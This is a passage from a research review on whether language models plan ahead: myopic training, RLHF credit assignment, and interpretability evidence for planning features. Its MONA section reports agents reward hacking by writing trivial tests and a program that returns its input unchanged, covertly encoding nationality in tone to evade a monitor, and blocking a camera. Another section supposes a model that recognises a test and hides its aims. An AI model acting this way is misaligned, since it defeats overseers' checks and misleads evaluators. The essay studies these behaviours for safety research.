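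The short passages probably make the gap look smaller than it would be in normal use. Information prepared at position 10 can be useful at no more than 54 later positions, whereas in a long document it could be useful at thousands.

Larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and from 70 million upwards, the gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training grew with size. They report the losses only in a chart. GPT-2 was trained from scratch, but the Pythia models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way. The researchers then trained them further on 10 million passages, either ordinarily or with the gradients cut. It isn't obvious how this affects the gap. The strictly myopic versions may have kept some pre-caching from pretraining, which would make the gap too small.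 Or the change of method may have disrupted computations that larger models relied on more and that a short training run could not replace, which would make the gap too large.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, had seen a similar pattern earlier. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, researchers there trained four ordinary and four strictly myopic models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each type, so the strictly myopic models didn't have to use settings chosen for the ordinary ones. The performance loss from strict myopia was minimal at the smallest size and increased with model size. The essay gives no numbers and includes a warning not to treat the runs as strong evidence. Still, the runs agree with the GPT-2 result at nearly the same model size, and they don't appear to have started from pretrained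 models, which complicated the GPT-2 result.

Newer experiments by Rofin and colleagues fit this pattern less well. They trained very small four-layer models on *TinyStories*, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs of each kind, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with strictly myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times the gap for GPT-2, even though these models are much smaller. Probes for grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun, worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so the extra loss doesn't seem to come from a failure to learn simple grammar.

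The difference may be partly due to the method. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after the model computes the keys and values, not before, so a later loss can't adjust how the model converts an earlier hidden state into keys and values. This is a stricter restriction than the one on GPT-2. Their runs were also short and used different data. The sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable, but the *TinyStories* result counts against any general claim that small language models hardly need these gradients.

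No published strictly myopic run appears to use a model larger than the largest Pythia model, which has 2.8 billion parameters. If the gap keeps growing with model size, it could be substantial in the far larger models that companies now deploy, but nobody has measured it there.

### Useless features without any pre-caching

A model can compute something that doesn't help it predict the next token even if no gradient from a later loss reached back to train that computation. Rofin and colleagues call one way this happens circuit sharing. A Transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that training develops because it helps at one position will often appear at others, even where it is useless.

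Because of circuit sharing, even a strictly myopic model can compute things at a position that aren't directed at the next token. It could retrieve facts at "The Eiffel Tower" because the same retrieval directly improves predictions at other positions, and not because any later loss trained it to prepare them at this one. This weakens Wu and colleagues' suggestion that such models might be safer or easier to interpret because everything they compute at a position would be directed at the next token.

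Rofin and colleagues also looked for pre-caching in an already trained model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into thousands of features. They then removed each feature at one position and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. A high ratio of later to immediate effects suggests pre-caching. Features related to computer code and the formal structure of text were especially common at both the high and low ends of this ratio.

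Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear predictor to guess tokens up to five places further ahead from the same hidden states. If pre-caching explains why hidden states reveal future tokens, this predictor should rely mostly on the features with high ratios, but it relied on them less than on the others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

That seems too strong. A feature that records an open bracket, for instance, could be essential to many later predictions without indicating which token comes five places ahead, so the linear predictor would rely little on it. The ratio also describes what a feature does in the finished model, which may differ from what caused it to develop. But the result does show that if future tokens can be read from a hidden state, this is poor evidence that the model prepared that information for later use.

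### When two jobs compete

Limited capacity can force a network to trade present accuracy for later accuracy, and an experiment with a modified Transformer suggests that this happens in practice. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) divides the same double sum into a prediction part (the diagonal) and a state part (everything above it). In a standard Transformer, both parts train the same hidden states. The modified version processes each token in two steps. One step reads the token and produces hidden states that later positions can always use. The other makes the prediction, and the model discards the hidden states from this step after a short window.

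Separating the two jobs lowered the loss at every size tested, by 0.042 with 53 million parameters and by 0.068 with 1.7 billion. But the modified model also does almost twice as much computation per training token. A control version with the same extra step, but with one set of hidden states still doing both jobs, lowered the largest model's loss by 0.048. Separation therefore accounts for only about 0.020 of the 0.068 improvement at that size.

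Most of these results come from single runs, although three runs at a smaller size confirmed the advantage. The experiment doesn't include a strictly myopic model, so it can't measure a myopia gap. It does add evidence that predicting and preparing interfere modestly with each other in models larger than the GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues tested.

### Preparing for later text is different from choosing it

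Since ordinary training uses later losses to adjust earlier computation, it might seem to teach a model to choose tokens that make the later text easier to predict. It doesn't, because of where those gradients can go. Two things leave position i during training. One is a set of hidden states, which later positions read. The other is a set of logits, which the training program compares with the true next token and then discards. Under teacher forcing, the token at the next position comes from the training text, whatever the logits were. So for every later position j,

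∂ℓⱼ / ∂(logits at i) = 0

All the terms above the diagonal pass through the hidden states. They can train a model to store useful information about what it has read, but they do not reward it for changing what comes next. So even with these terms, next-token training does not train a model to favour "~!@" in the earlier thought experiment, although the string of a's that follows is very easy to predict.

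When capacity is limited, preparing for later text can still make the prediction of a label worse. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt, and "A" follows the first kind 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time. A model that can tell them apart has an average loss of about 0.33 on the label. If it uses that capacity to prepare for later text instead, it may have to give "A" a probability of 0.5 in both cases, which raises the loss to 0.69. Ordinary training will favor this if the preparation lowers the loss on later tokens by more than 0.37, but strictly myopic training would not.

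The model does sacrifice present accuracy for later accuracy here, as the shared part of Oesterheld's toy model does. But this only blurs its prediction and isn't steering. The model gives "A" too little probability after one kind of prompt and too much after the other, while its average stays right. The prediction is blurred because that frees capacity, so it would be blurred in the same way whichever label led to abusive text.

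In a real network the errors needn't be so symmetrical, and a model that had lost some information about its context could favour the helpful label by accident. But this bias raises the present loss and brings no later benefit by itself, so training will remove it wherever the model has the capacity. The gradient would not make such errors consistently favour the label with the more pleasant or more predictable continuation.

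These gradients could also contribute to steering by helping the model connect a label with the text beside it. On the association explanation, the hidden states at the abusive words record both that the words are abusive and that they belong to option A. The information that they are abusive is probably a breadcrumb, since it helps the model predict the next abusive word. The option letter is much less useful at those positions and becomes important only after "Answer:". Recording the letter resembles the task in which each position had to record whether it came after an "A", which strictly myopic models learned badly.

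A strictly myopic model might therefore steer less than an ordinary one only because it is worse at remembering which text belongs to which label, and this could be mistaken for a loss of foresight. Experiments that use such models as controls would need to check for this, for instance by asking each model which option contains the insult.

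## When training rewards a token for what follows it

Next-token training can't reward a token for changing what comes next. Reinforcement learning with a whole-completion reward can, so it is no longer myopic.

### How a late penalty reaches an early token

RLHF usually relies on policy-gradient algorithms. In the simplest one, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x, the answer gets a reward R, and the training program changes the model's parameters by

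η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here η sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. Each ∇ term is the direction to move the parameters to make one token of the answer more probable. Next-token training would use the same sum if y were a text in its training data. Reinforcement learning multiplies the sum by R − b, so answers whose reward is above the baseline become more probable and those below it less probable. If the multiplier were 1 for highly rated answers and 0 for the rest, the update would be filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples.

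In the earlier example, a model chooses "A" and "B" equally often, and toxic text follows "A" 90% of the time but never follows "B". If a toxic answer earns −1 and a clean one earns 0, the average reward b is −0.45. Suppose the model writes "A", then nine harmless tokens, then an insult. R − b is −0.55, and it multiplies the terms for all eleven tokens, so the update pushes down the probability of the label and the nine harmless tokens as well as the insult.

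One answer can't show which token was to blame. Over many answers, the blame settles on the tokens that make a bad ending more likely:

| Answer | Share of samples | R − b | Change in the logit of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", then toxic text | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.275η |
| "A", then clean text | 0.05 | +0.45 | +0.225η |
| "B", then clean text | 0.50 | +0.45 | −0.225η |

The average change is −0.225η, and the logit of "B" rises by the same amount. For any two labels, the average change in the logit of "A" is

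η × P(A) × P(B) × (average reward after "A" − average reward after "B")

The label can be completely neutral in itself. Only the rewards that follow it matter.

Compare this with a reward that counts only the immediate step:

η × Σₜ (rₜ − bₜ) × ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the score of token t alone and bₜ is its baseline. "A" and "B" both score 0, so their logits stay where they are. The insult still loses probability. A model trained like this would keep choosing "A" half the time and learn to write something else where the insult used to be.

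A discount factor γ covers the cases in between by multiplying a reward by γ for each token of distance from the choice. With γ = 0.9, the label gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the penalty for an insult ten tokens later. It gets none of the penalty with γ = 0 and all of it with γ = 1, the usual setting in RLHF.

In this example, training also changes the label faster than the insult. If the choice between toxic and clean continuations after "A" has its own two logits, the average first update to the toxic logit is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 (times η) in size, a fifth of the update to the label's logit. It is smaller because the model already gives the toxic continuation a 90% probability, and these updates shrink as a probability nears 0 or 1. So the model would learn to avoid "A" before it learned to write a clean continuation after "A". A real network uses the same parameters for both choices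 and also learns from other prompts, so the order could differ.

Once the model stops writing toxic text, the two average rewards are equal and the reward no longer changes the label's probability. Unless a KL penalty pulls that probability back towards its original value, the earlier change remains, just as filtered fine-tuning can leave a model avoiding "A" after it has stopped writing toxic text.

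### Stories that ended in wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, retells a story janus heard from Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when it happened. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's stories ended up at a wedding party, apparently because no other text scored as well.

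Most of the transitions made sense within the story, but at least once the model ended it with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. A section break is neutral, like an option label, so scoring each token on its own cheerfulness would give no reason to favour it. Rewarding the whole completion would give a reason if stories scored better after a break than without one.

janus suggests that the break may be an example of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving towards a larger set of possible outcomes, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. That is a lot to hang on one remembered case. The policy gradient raises the probability of section breaks wherever they tend to come before high scores, and a model could pick up this habit without working out where any particular story might go.

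The evidence is also second-hand. The post includes no samples or figures for the wedding parties. Christiano told janus that the prompts all came from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI never investigated further. janus predicted that breaks would be more common when a story couldn't plausibly get to a wedding quickly, and more common still after further training, but the post reports no test of either prediction.

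A related case is better documented. OpenAI published samples from a summariser that it had trained too hard against a reward model, and janus reproduces some of them. The summaries all follow one template, including the misspelling "postponees". This confirms that too much optimisation can make a model's writing uniform, but not that it makes a model choose neutral tokens because of what they lead to.

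A model's tendency to return to the same ending also doesn't show that it was trained with a reward for the whole completion. janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", changed words partway through its answer and let it continue. The model usually came back to much the same conclusion, once word for word. This resembled pursuit of a goal, even though OpenAI had trained the model by filtered fine-tuning rather than RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports that text-davinci-002 collapsed onto a few stock answers more strongly than RLHF models did, and that some RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

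### The same rewards with short and long horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison using the Google DeepMind method that David Lindner described. In *MONA*, they trained pairs of agents on identical rewards and varied only how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions. They were looking for multi-step reward hacks, which are unwanted strategies that earn a high score through at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own.

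A step here is a whole output, such as a reply, rather than a token. At each step, an ordinary agent learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step. A MONA agent maximises r₁ alone, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. To train a network this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded run into one-step episodes and apply the usual policy-gradient update.

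All the tokens in a step still share that step's reward, so a MONA agent would learn to avoid "A" if the insult came in the same reply. By this standard, RLHF on single replies is also myopic, since no reply gets credit for the replies that come after it.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on difficulty. The program then earned up to 1 point for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A very easy test is therefore like an option label, because writing it doesn't lower the score for the tests, and it affects the reward only later, when the program is scored.

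Both kinds of agent improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the ordinary agents were writing trivial tests. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each kind, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward but did worse on high-quality tests that they hadn't written. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both kinds of agent had tried such strategies during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

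The setup was somewhat artificial. The researchers used a prompt saying that the model was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. They believe this affected what the agents explored.

The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

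The MONA agents reached roughly that limit and the ordinary agents exceeded it, although the monitor barely penalized either kind. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries, a Welsh applicant had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores did not.

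Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the ordinary agents were coordinating with their later selves by giving the summaries to a frozen model that hadn't learned any code. Early in training, the agents did only slightly better than the frozen model, so the tone must have been swaying any reader. Their advantage grew later, which suggests they had learned to write a signal in the first step and read it in the second.

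In Camera Dropbox, a game on a grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The game ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The second box earns 1, while the moves in a game lose at most 0.5 because a game lasts at most 50 moves. Blocking the camera therefore earns more reward whenever there is time to do it and push both boxes in.

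Agents that optimised one step ahead, with accurate approval from the overseer, pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, more of them blocked the camera. With neural networks, ordinary training again led to blocking over ten trials, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. MONA also trained the blocking out of a network that had started out always doing it, so its effect wasn't just due to agents failing to discover the trick.

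These comparisons are strong evidence that rewarding actions for their later consequences can create strategies that span several steps. But they don't show that an agent's horizon can be inferred from its results. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 in total and a two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks best at first also happens to end best. A myopic agent can also carry out the first half of a hack by accident. And MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as a program that stores the expected answer to each test.

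A short horizon also fails if the immediate reward already depends on the outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by having a frozen model complete the task and checking its decision. Training still optimised one step at a time, but the agents again encoded nationality. Rewarding a whole completion has a similar effect on tokens, because the score for "A" already reflects the insult ten tokens later.

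But approval that doesn't depend on outcomes may be hard to provide. The gridworld result relied on approval calculated from a perfect solution to the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent follow-up, replaced that with approval that a model had to learn. In small pilot runs, the best version never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. The follow-up attributes the low rate to weak optimisation. An agent that rarely finishes its task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking isn't very reassuring.

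### A prisoner's dilemma against one's later self

Even a learner with a discount factor of zero can act as if it were investing in its future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
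| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present round's reward by ½ and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. A learner that counts only the present reward should defect, because defecting gives a higher present reward in both rows.

Learners that used the simple policy gradient with γ = 0 almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward and the inner learning rule hadn't changed.

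One reason is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than the learners do. But cooperation appeared even when the loop compared their results after every round. An agent that switches to defecting scores ½ once and then −½ each round, while the cooperators score 0, so selection soon disfavors it. When Krueger and colleagues used a second policy-gradient learner as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if that learner added up rewards over more than one round.

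An outer loop can also lead a program to make worse predictions now so that later ones are easier. In a companion test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was 0. If it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. The program didn't learn to exploit this with ordinary gradient descent alone, but it often did when population-based training was added. Developers who train several models and keep the one with the best long-run results are running a mild outer loop by hand, so a myopic loss function doesn't guarantee that the whole training process was myopic.

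More strangely, an agent trained by Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This algorithm keeps an average of the immediate rewards for each action. In this experiment, it chose the action with the higher average, except for the 10% of the time when it chose at random.

The explanation is a mistake about credit. Let *a* be the share of cooperative moves that came after a cooperative move, and *d* the share of defections that did. The table then gives

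average reward for cooperating = *a* − 1

average reward for defecting = *d* − ½

If the previous move were unrelated to the present one, *a* and *d* would be equal, and defecting would look better by ½. But an agent that repeats the same move for long stretches mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so *a* is larger than *d*. In the cooperative runs, the agent credited its present cooperation with a reward that its previous cooperation had earned. Both averages were about −0.07 in those runs, which implies that *a* was about 0.93 and *d* about 0.43.

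This happened only when the agent started out having just cooperated and with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. Still, the experiment shows that a rule with no term for later reward can produce behaviour that sacrifices reward now for more later.

Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by rotating the learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited whichever learner came next. With rotation, none of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time. Rotation also brought the outer-loop results close to normal, though some small populations still cooperated in up to 20% of rounds.

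### Could a language model take this test?

The game tests learning algorithms, but a pretrained language model has already done most of its learning. To test such a model with the game, researchers would have to give it the goal. A proposal from November 2023 considered two ways to do this but included no results.

The simpler way is to explain the rewards in a prompt and see what the model does, but the result would be hard to interpret. A language model is trained on a lot of text about people who make sacrifices for their own future. If it cooperates, it may just be predicting what a far-sighted character would do, as when it predicts a strong chess player's moves. If it doesn't, a different wording could still bring out a character that does.

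Researchers could try to move the test away from anything the model might imitate, for example by writing it in an invented language. They could also check whether the model cooperates across a wide range of prompts, which would be harder to attribute to one character. Neither idea fully separates the model from its characters, since a model might carry a general habit of patience into unfamiliar settings.

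The second way is to fine-tune the model on the game by reinforcement learning with a discount of zero. Each cooperative move then lowers its reward by ½, so training should weaken a habit of cooperating that came only from imitation. Given the Q-learning result, it seems premature to treat continued cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the system was malign, as the proposal would. The researchers would first need to rule out a mistake in credit assignment, for example by rotating the model between copies of the game.

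Defection wouldn't settle the matter either. The game is simple and its description is public, so a capable model might recognise the test and hide its aims by defecting, as the researchers hoped it would.

### Training on text that models wrote

Next-token training is consequence-blind because the training text doesn't depend on the model's output. That assumption holds less well as more web text comes from language models and as developers fine-tune on samples from their own systems.

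Suppose that in some context a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7, and all later training text for that context comes from the model itself. "A" will then be the next token 70% of the time, so the prediction was correct. Any other probability would also have been correct, whereas with human text only one is. But the average loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.61 at 0.7 and 0.33 at 0.9, so a model could lower its future loss by making its own writing more predictable.

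An ordinary training step doesn't act on this opportunity. It treats the samples as fixed text, and because their frequencies already match the model's probabilities, the average gradient on each logit is zero. Krueger and colleagues would call the incentive present but hidden, because the behaviour would improve the score but the learner has no way of discovering that.

Selecting among models can reward a token for what follows it. If developers train several generations of models on their own output and keep the line with the lowest loss, they favour models that write predictable text. Repeated filtered fine-tuning also favours tokens that lead to high ratings. Training on text from an older or different model has a milder effect, because that text already exists when training starts and the new model can't influence it.

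*How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggests, more speculatively, that a model might detect that it is reading its own output, because generated text gradually drifts away from human writing. Its best prediction of the next token would then depend on what it expected itself to write, and the essay says it isn't clear what such a model should output. The essay also claims that larger models often become aware that they are generating text. Some commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration, while one said they had seen the same thing in a larger model but couldn't share the outputs. Removing model-written text from the training data might not prevent this awareness, because even a model trained only on human writing reads its own words whenever it generates an answer.

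## What is found inside models that choose words ahead

Researchers may be able to tell whether a model works out later words before it writes the current one by examining its hidden states, since its training scores and choice of tokens can't settle the question. They can look in the hidden states for a representation of a word the model hasn't written yet, change it, and check which words come out differently.

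### Reading a later word is not enough

The simplest approach uses a probe to predict, from a model's hidden state at one position, something the model will write later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe isn't evidence of planning, though some researchers have treated it that way. A model that always writes the same token, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, is easy to predict many tokens ahead even though it isn't planning. Probes can also find information that the model never uses.

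Hanna and Ameisen tested one such case. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a probe to predict which of the four most common animals the model would introduce, based on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. Next they took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at that last token, in every layer, from one prompt to the other. If those states had determined the animal, it should have switched to the other prompt's animal. In every model they tested, this happened less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

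The models may still have had a plan, since they could read the earlier tokens of the original prompt and the choice may depend on information stored there. But the position where the probe found information turned out to matter very little. The stories showed no sign of preparation either. In "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would suit almost any animal.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning, meaning planning that a model doesn't write out, by two causal conditions. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that

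1. causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write words before it that make it fit (backward planning).

Given "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and that representation might later cause it to write "Austin". This would meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if the representation also caused the model to write "is" before "Austin", which is unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

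### Splitting a calculation into features

To test these conditions, researchers first have to find the representation. A hidden state mixes many concepts in the same numbers, so Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders to separate them. Each layer of a Transformer contains an MLP, a block that processes every position separately. A transcoder is an additional network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input through a very long list of numbers called features. There are 163,840 features per layer here, most of which are zero at any one time. Ideally, a feature is active for a single concept, which researchers identify from the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it raises. A feature circuit maps how the active features affect each other and the final logits. The direct effects in this map are exact only with the attention pattern held fixed, and anything the transcoder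 fails to reproduce appears as an error term. So researchers also change features and observe how the output changes. A feature that meets both conditions is a planning feature.

### Choosing "an" for "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave one worked example and then an unfinished description, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The correct article was "an" for 105 of the 458 descriptions.

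The measure was recall, which is how often the model's most probable next token was the correct article, calculated separately for cases needing "a" and cases needing "an". Every model's recall for "a" was above 0.8. The two smallest models always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose steadily through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8.

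In the largest model's circuits, features for accounting and accountants are already active at the word "is". These activate features that raise the logit of "an". To check this across all the examples, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a candidate if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either it promoted the expected noun or that noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

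When a model had chosen the right article, they then set the candidate features to zero, which lowered the probability of a correct "an". When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which sharply raised the probability of "an", including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, and boosting them didn't help. When the right article was "a", neither change to the candidate features made much difference. That makes sense if "a" is the default and a model needs to know the noun only to choose "an".

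Features for nouns like "accountant" must exert much of their influence on the choice between "a" and "an" through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes with all the other features frozen, so that the noun features could act only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features hurt as often as it helped. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, in which the "accountant" feature raises the logit of "an" directly because the two have similar representations, while some other mechanism raises both articles whenever a noun is due.

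The middle-sized models seem to have the same mechanism in an unfinished form. When they failed on "an" examples, they had far fewer active noun features than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active noun features whether it succeeded or failed.

### "There are 1 dog"

In another task, the model had to complete text of the form "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The correct verb was "is" if one animal remained and "are" otherwise, so the model had to do the subtraction before choosing the verb. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to choose "is", while those with 8 billion or more chose it every time.

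The small models could subtract, because they still gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb. They produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they reached it but didn't use it to choose the verb before it. This test separates planning from ability at the task more clearly than the test with articles does, because a model that picks the wrong article might not know the noun.

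The largest models behaved differently when they received the wrong verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write "1", which fit the grammar but was the wrong number of animals, instead of any answer they had worked out in advance.

A possible objection to the first task is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit several tokens long, in which case choosing the article would be no more of a plan than starting a long word. It is much harder to believe that a model treats "is 1 dog", from the verb task, this way. Changing the features had similar effects in the verb task, though again only on examples that needed the rarer word, "is".

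Results in other languages were mixed. Recall for the Spanish article "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the features had little effect, mainly because the models had few features for the coming noun. In Chinese, where the measure word depends on the noun, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one expected noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match in 20% of cases for the smallest model and about 52% for the best. They used only ten sentences, combined in pairs.

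### What happens in base models

The models in these experiments had been trained further after pretraining, so the results don't show where the ability came from. Hanna and Ameisen therefore gave the same tasks to the base versions of the Qwen-3 models. The base models did slightly better on the article task, with higher recall for "an" than the fine-tuned versions from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. They did much worse on the verb task and never reached high recall for "is", although they too could produce the right number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, whereas the verb task involves arithmetic, which fine-tuning emphasises.

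This comparison covers only behaviour. It shows that models don't need fine-tuning to choose "an" correctly, but Hanna and Ameisen don't report circuits for the base models, so it can't show that those models use planning features to do so.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, provide causal evidence from base models. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, covering the base and fine-tuned versions of nearly every model. Their method doesn't need transcoders. For each pair of answers, such as "elephant" and "whale", they collected questions that suggest one or the other, averaged the hidden states at the end of each set, and calculated

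vector = 1.5 × (average for the new answer − average for the original answer)

They then added this vector to the hidden state at a single token of a new question. (The usual name for this is activation steering, but it is an intervention by researchers, unlike the steering in Murphy and Kinniment's experiment.)

Adding the vector changed the answers, and in all 23 models it also changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. By this measure, planning appears at 1 billion parameters rather than 14 billion. But the two results differ less than those sizes suggest. A model can shift some probability towards "an" without making it the most probable token, and Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly. Hanna and Ameisen also found planning that partly worked at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

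The vector method is less specific than changing individual features. If a base model expects "an elephant", its hidden state at the end of the question may represent "an" as well as "elephant". The vector would carry both, so the article could change without the noun causing it. Freezing the other calculations, as in the Qwen-3 control, would help rule this out.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning features in the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders to find features. A planning feature had to meet two criteria. First, it had to promote a token that the model writes later. Second, suppressing it at an earlier position had to change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later token, and remove the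 later token from the output. They excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt or the suppression turned the output into nonsense.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 problems from a standard set of short programming tasks, choosing ones the fine-tuned model could solve. They classified 24 of these and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which in Python requires the expression "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

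This fits planning, but part of the second criterion is met almost automatically here, because closing the bracket forces the later tokens to change and leaves no place for the "1". The case for planning therefore depends heavily on the feature representing a coming "1" and not something else, such as the need for a sorting rule.

The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems about 1.3% of the time. However, the planning problems may have been harder, and the fine-tuned model's perfect score follows from how the researchers chose the problems.

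One problem asked for a formula containing the factor (n + 2). The base model had features for the "2" but also for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the right one. On another problem, it aimed for the function "max" when it should have sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model.

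### Planning a rhyme

An article comes only one token before its noun. Rhymes allow a longer plan, because a poet who knows how a line will end can prepare for it over the whole line.

Anthropic researchers found the best-known example in 2025, in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the features affected the middle of the line as well as its end. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

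This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar and colleagues add that the model is closed, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the result.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. They used 985 opening lines written by a model, to avoid couplets that the Qwen-3 models might have memorised. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, or about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. Judging by the circuits, these models plan little when they begin the second line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it finds the sound to match. Boosting those features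 made the models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were carrying a rhyme forward. The words in the middle of the second line often changed too, which would count as backward planning only if the new words suited the new rhyme better. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the second line and had the models complete it again, with the new rhyme features still inserted. The models found the new rhyme about equally often after the changed words and the original ones, so they weren't preparing for the rhyme.

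A few of the couplets were exceptions. In some, a feature for a particular word such as "night" was active shortly before the rhyme, and the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued ordinary children's stories. With a feature for "dream" boosted, for example, a model might write "had a recurring dream". These plans cover a short phrase at most, and even for the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

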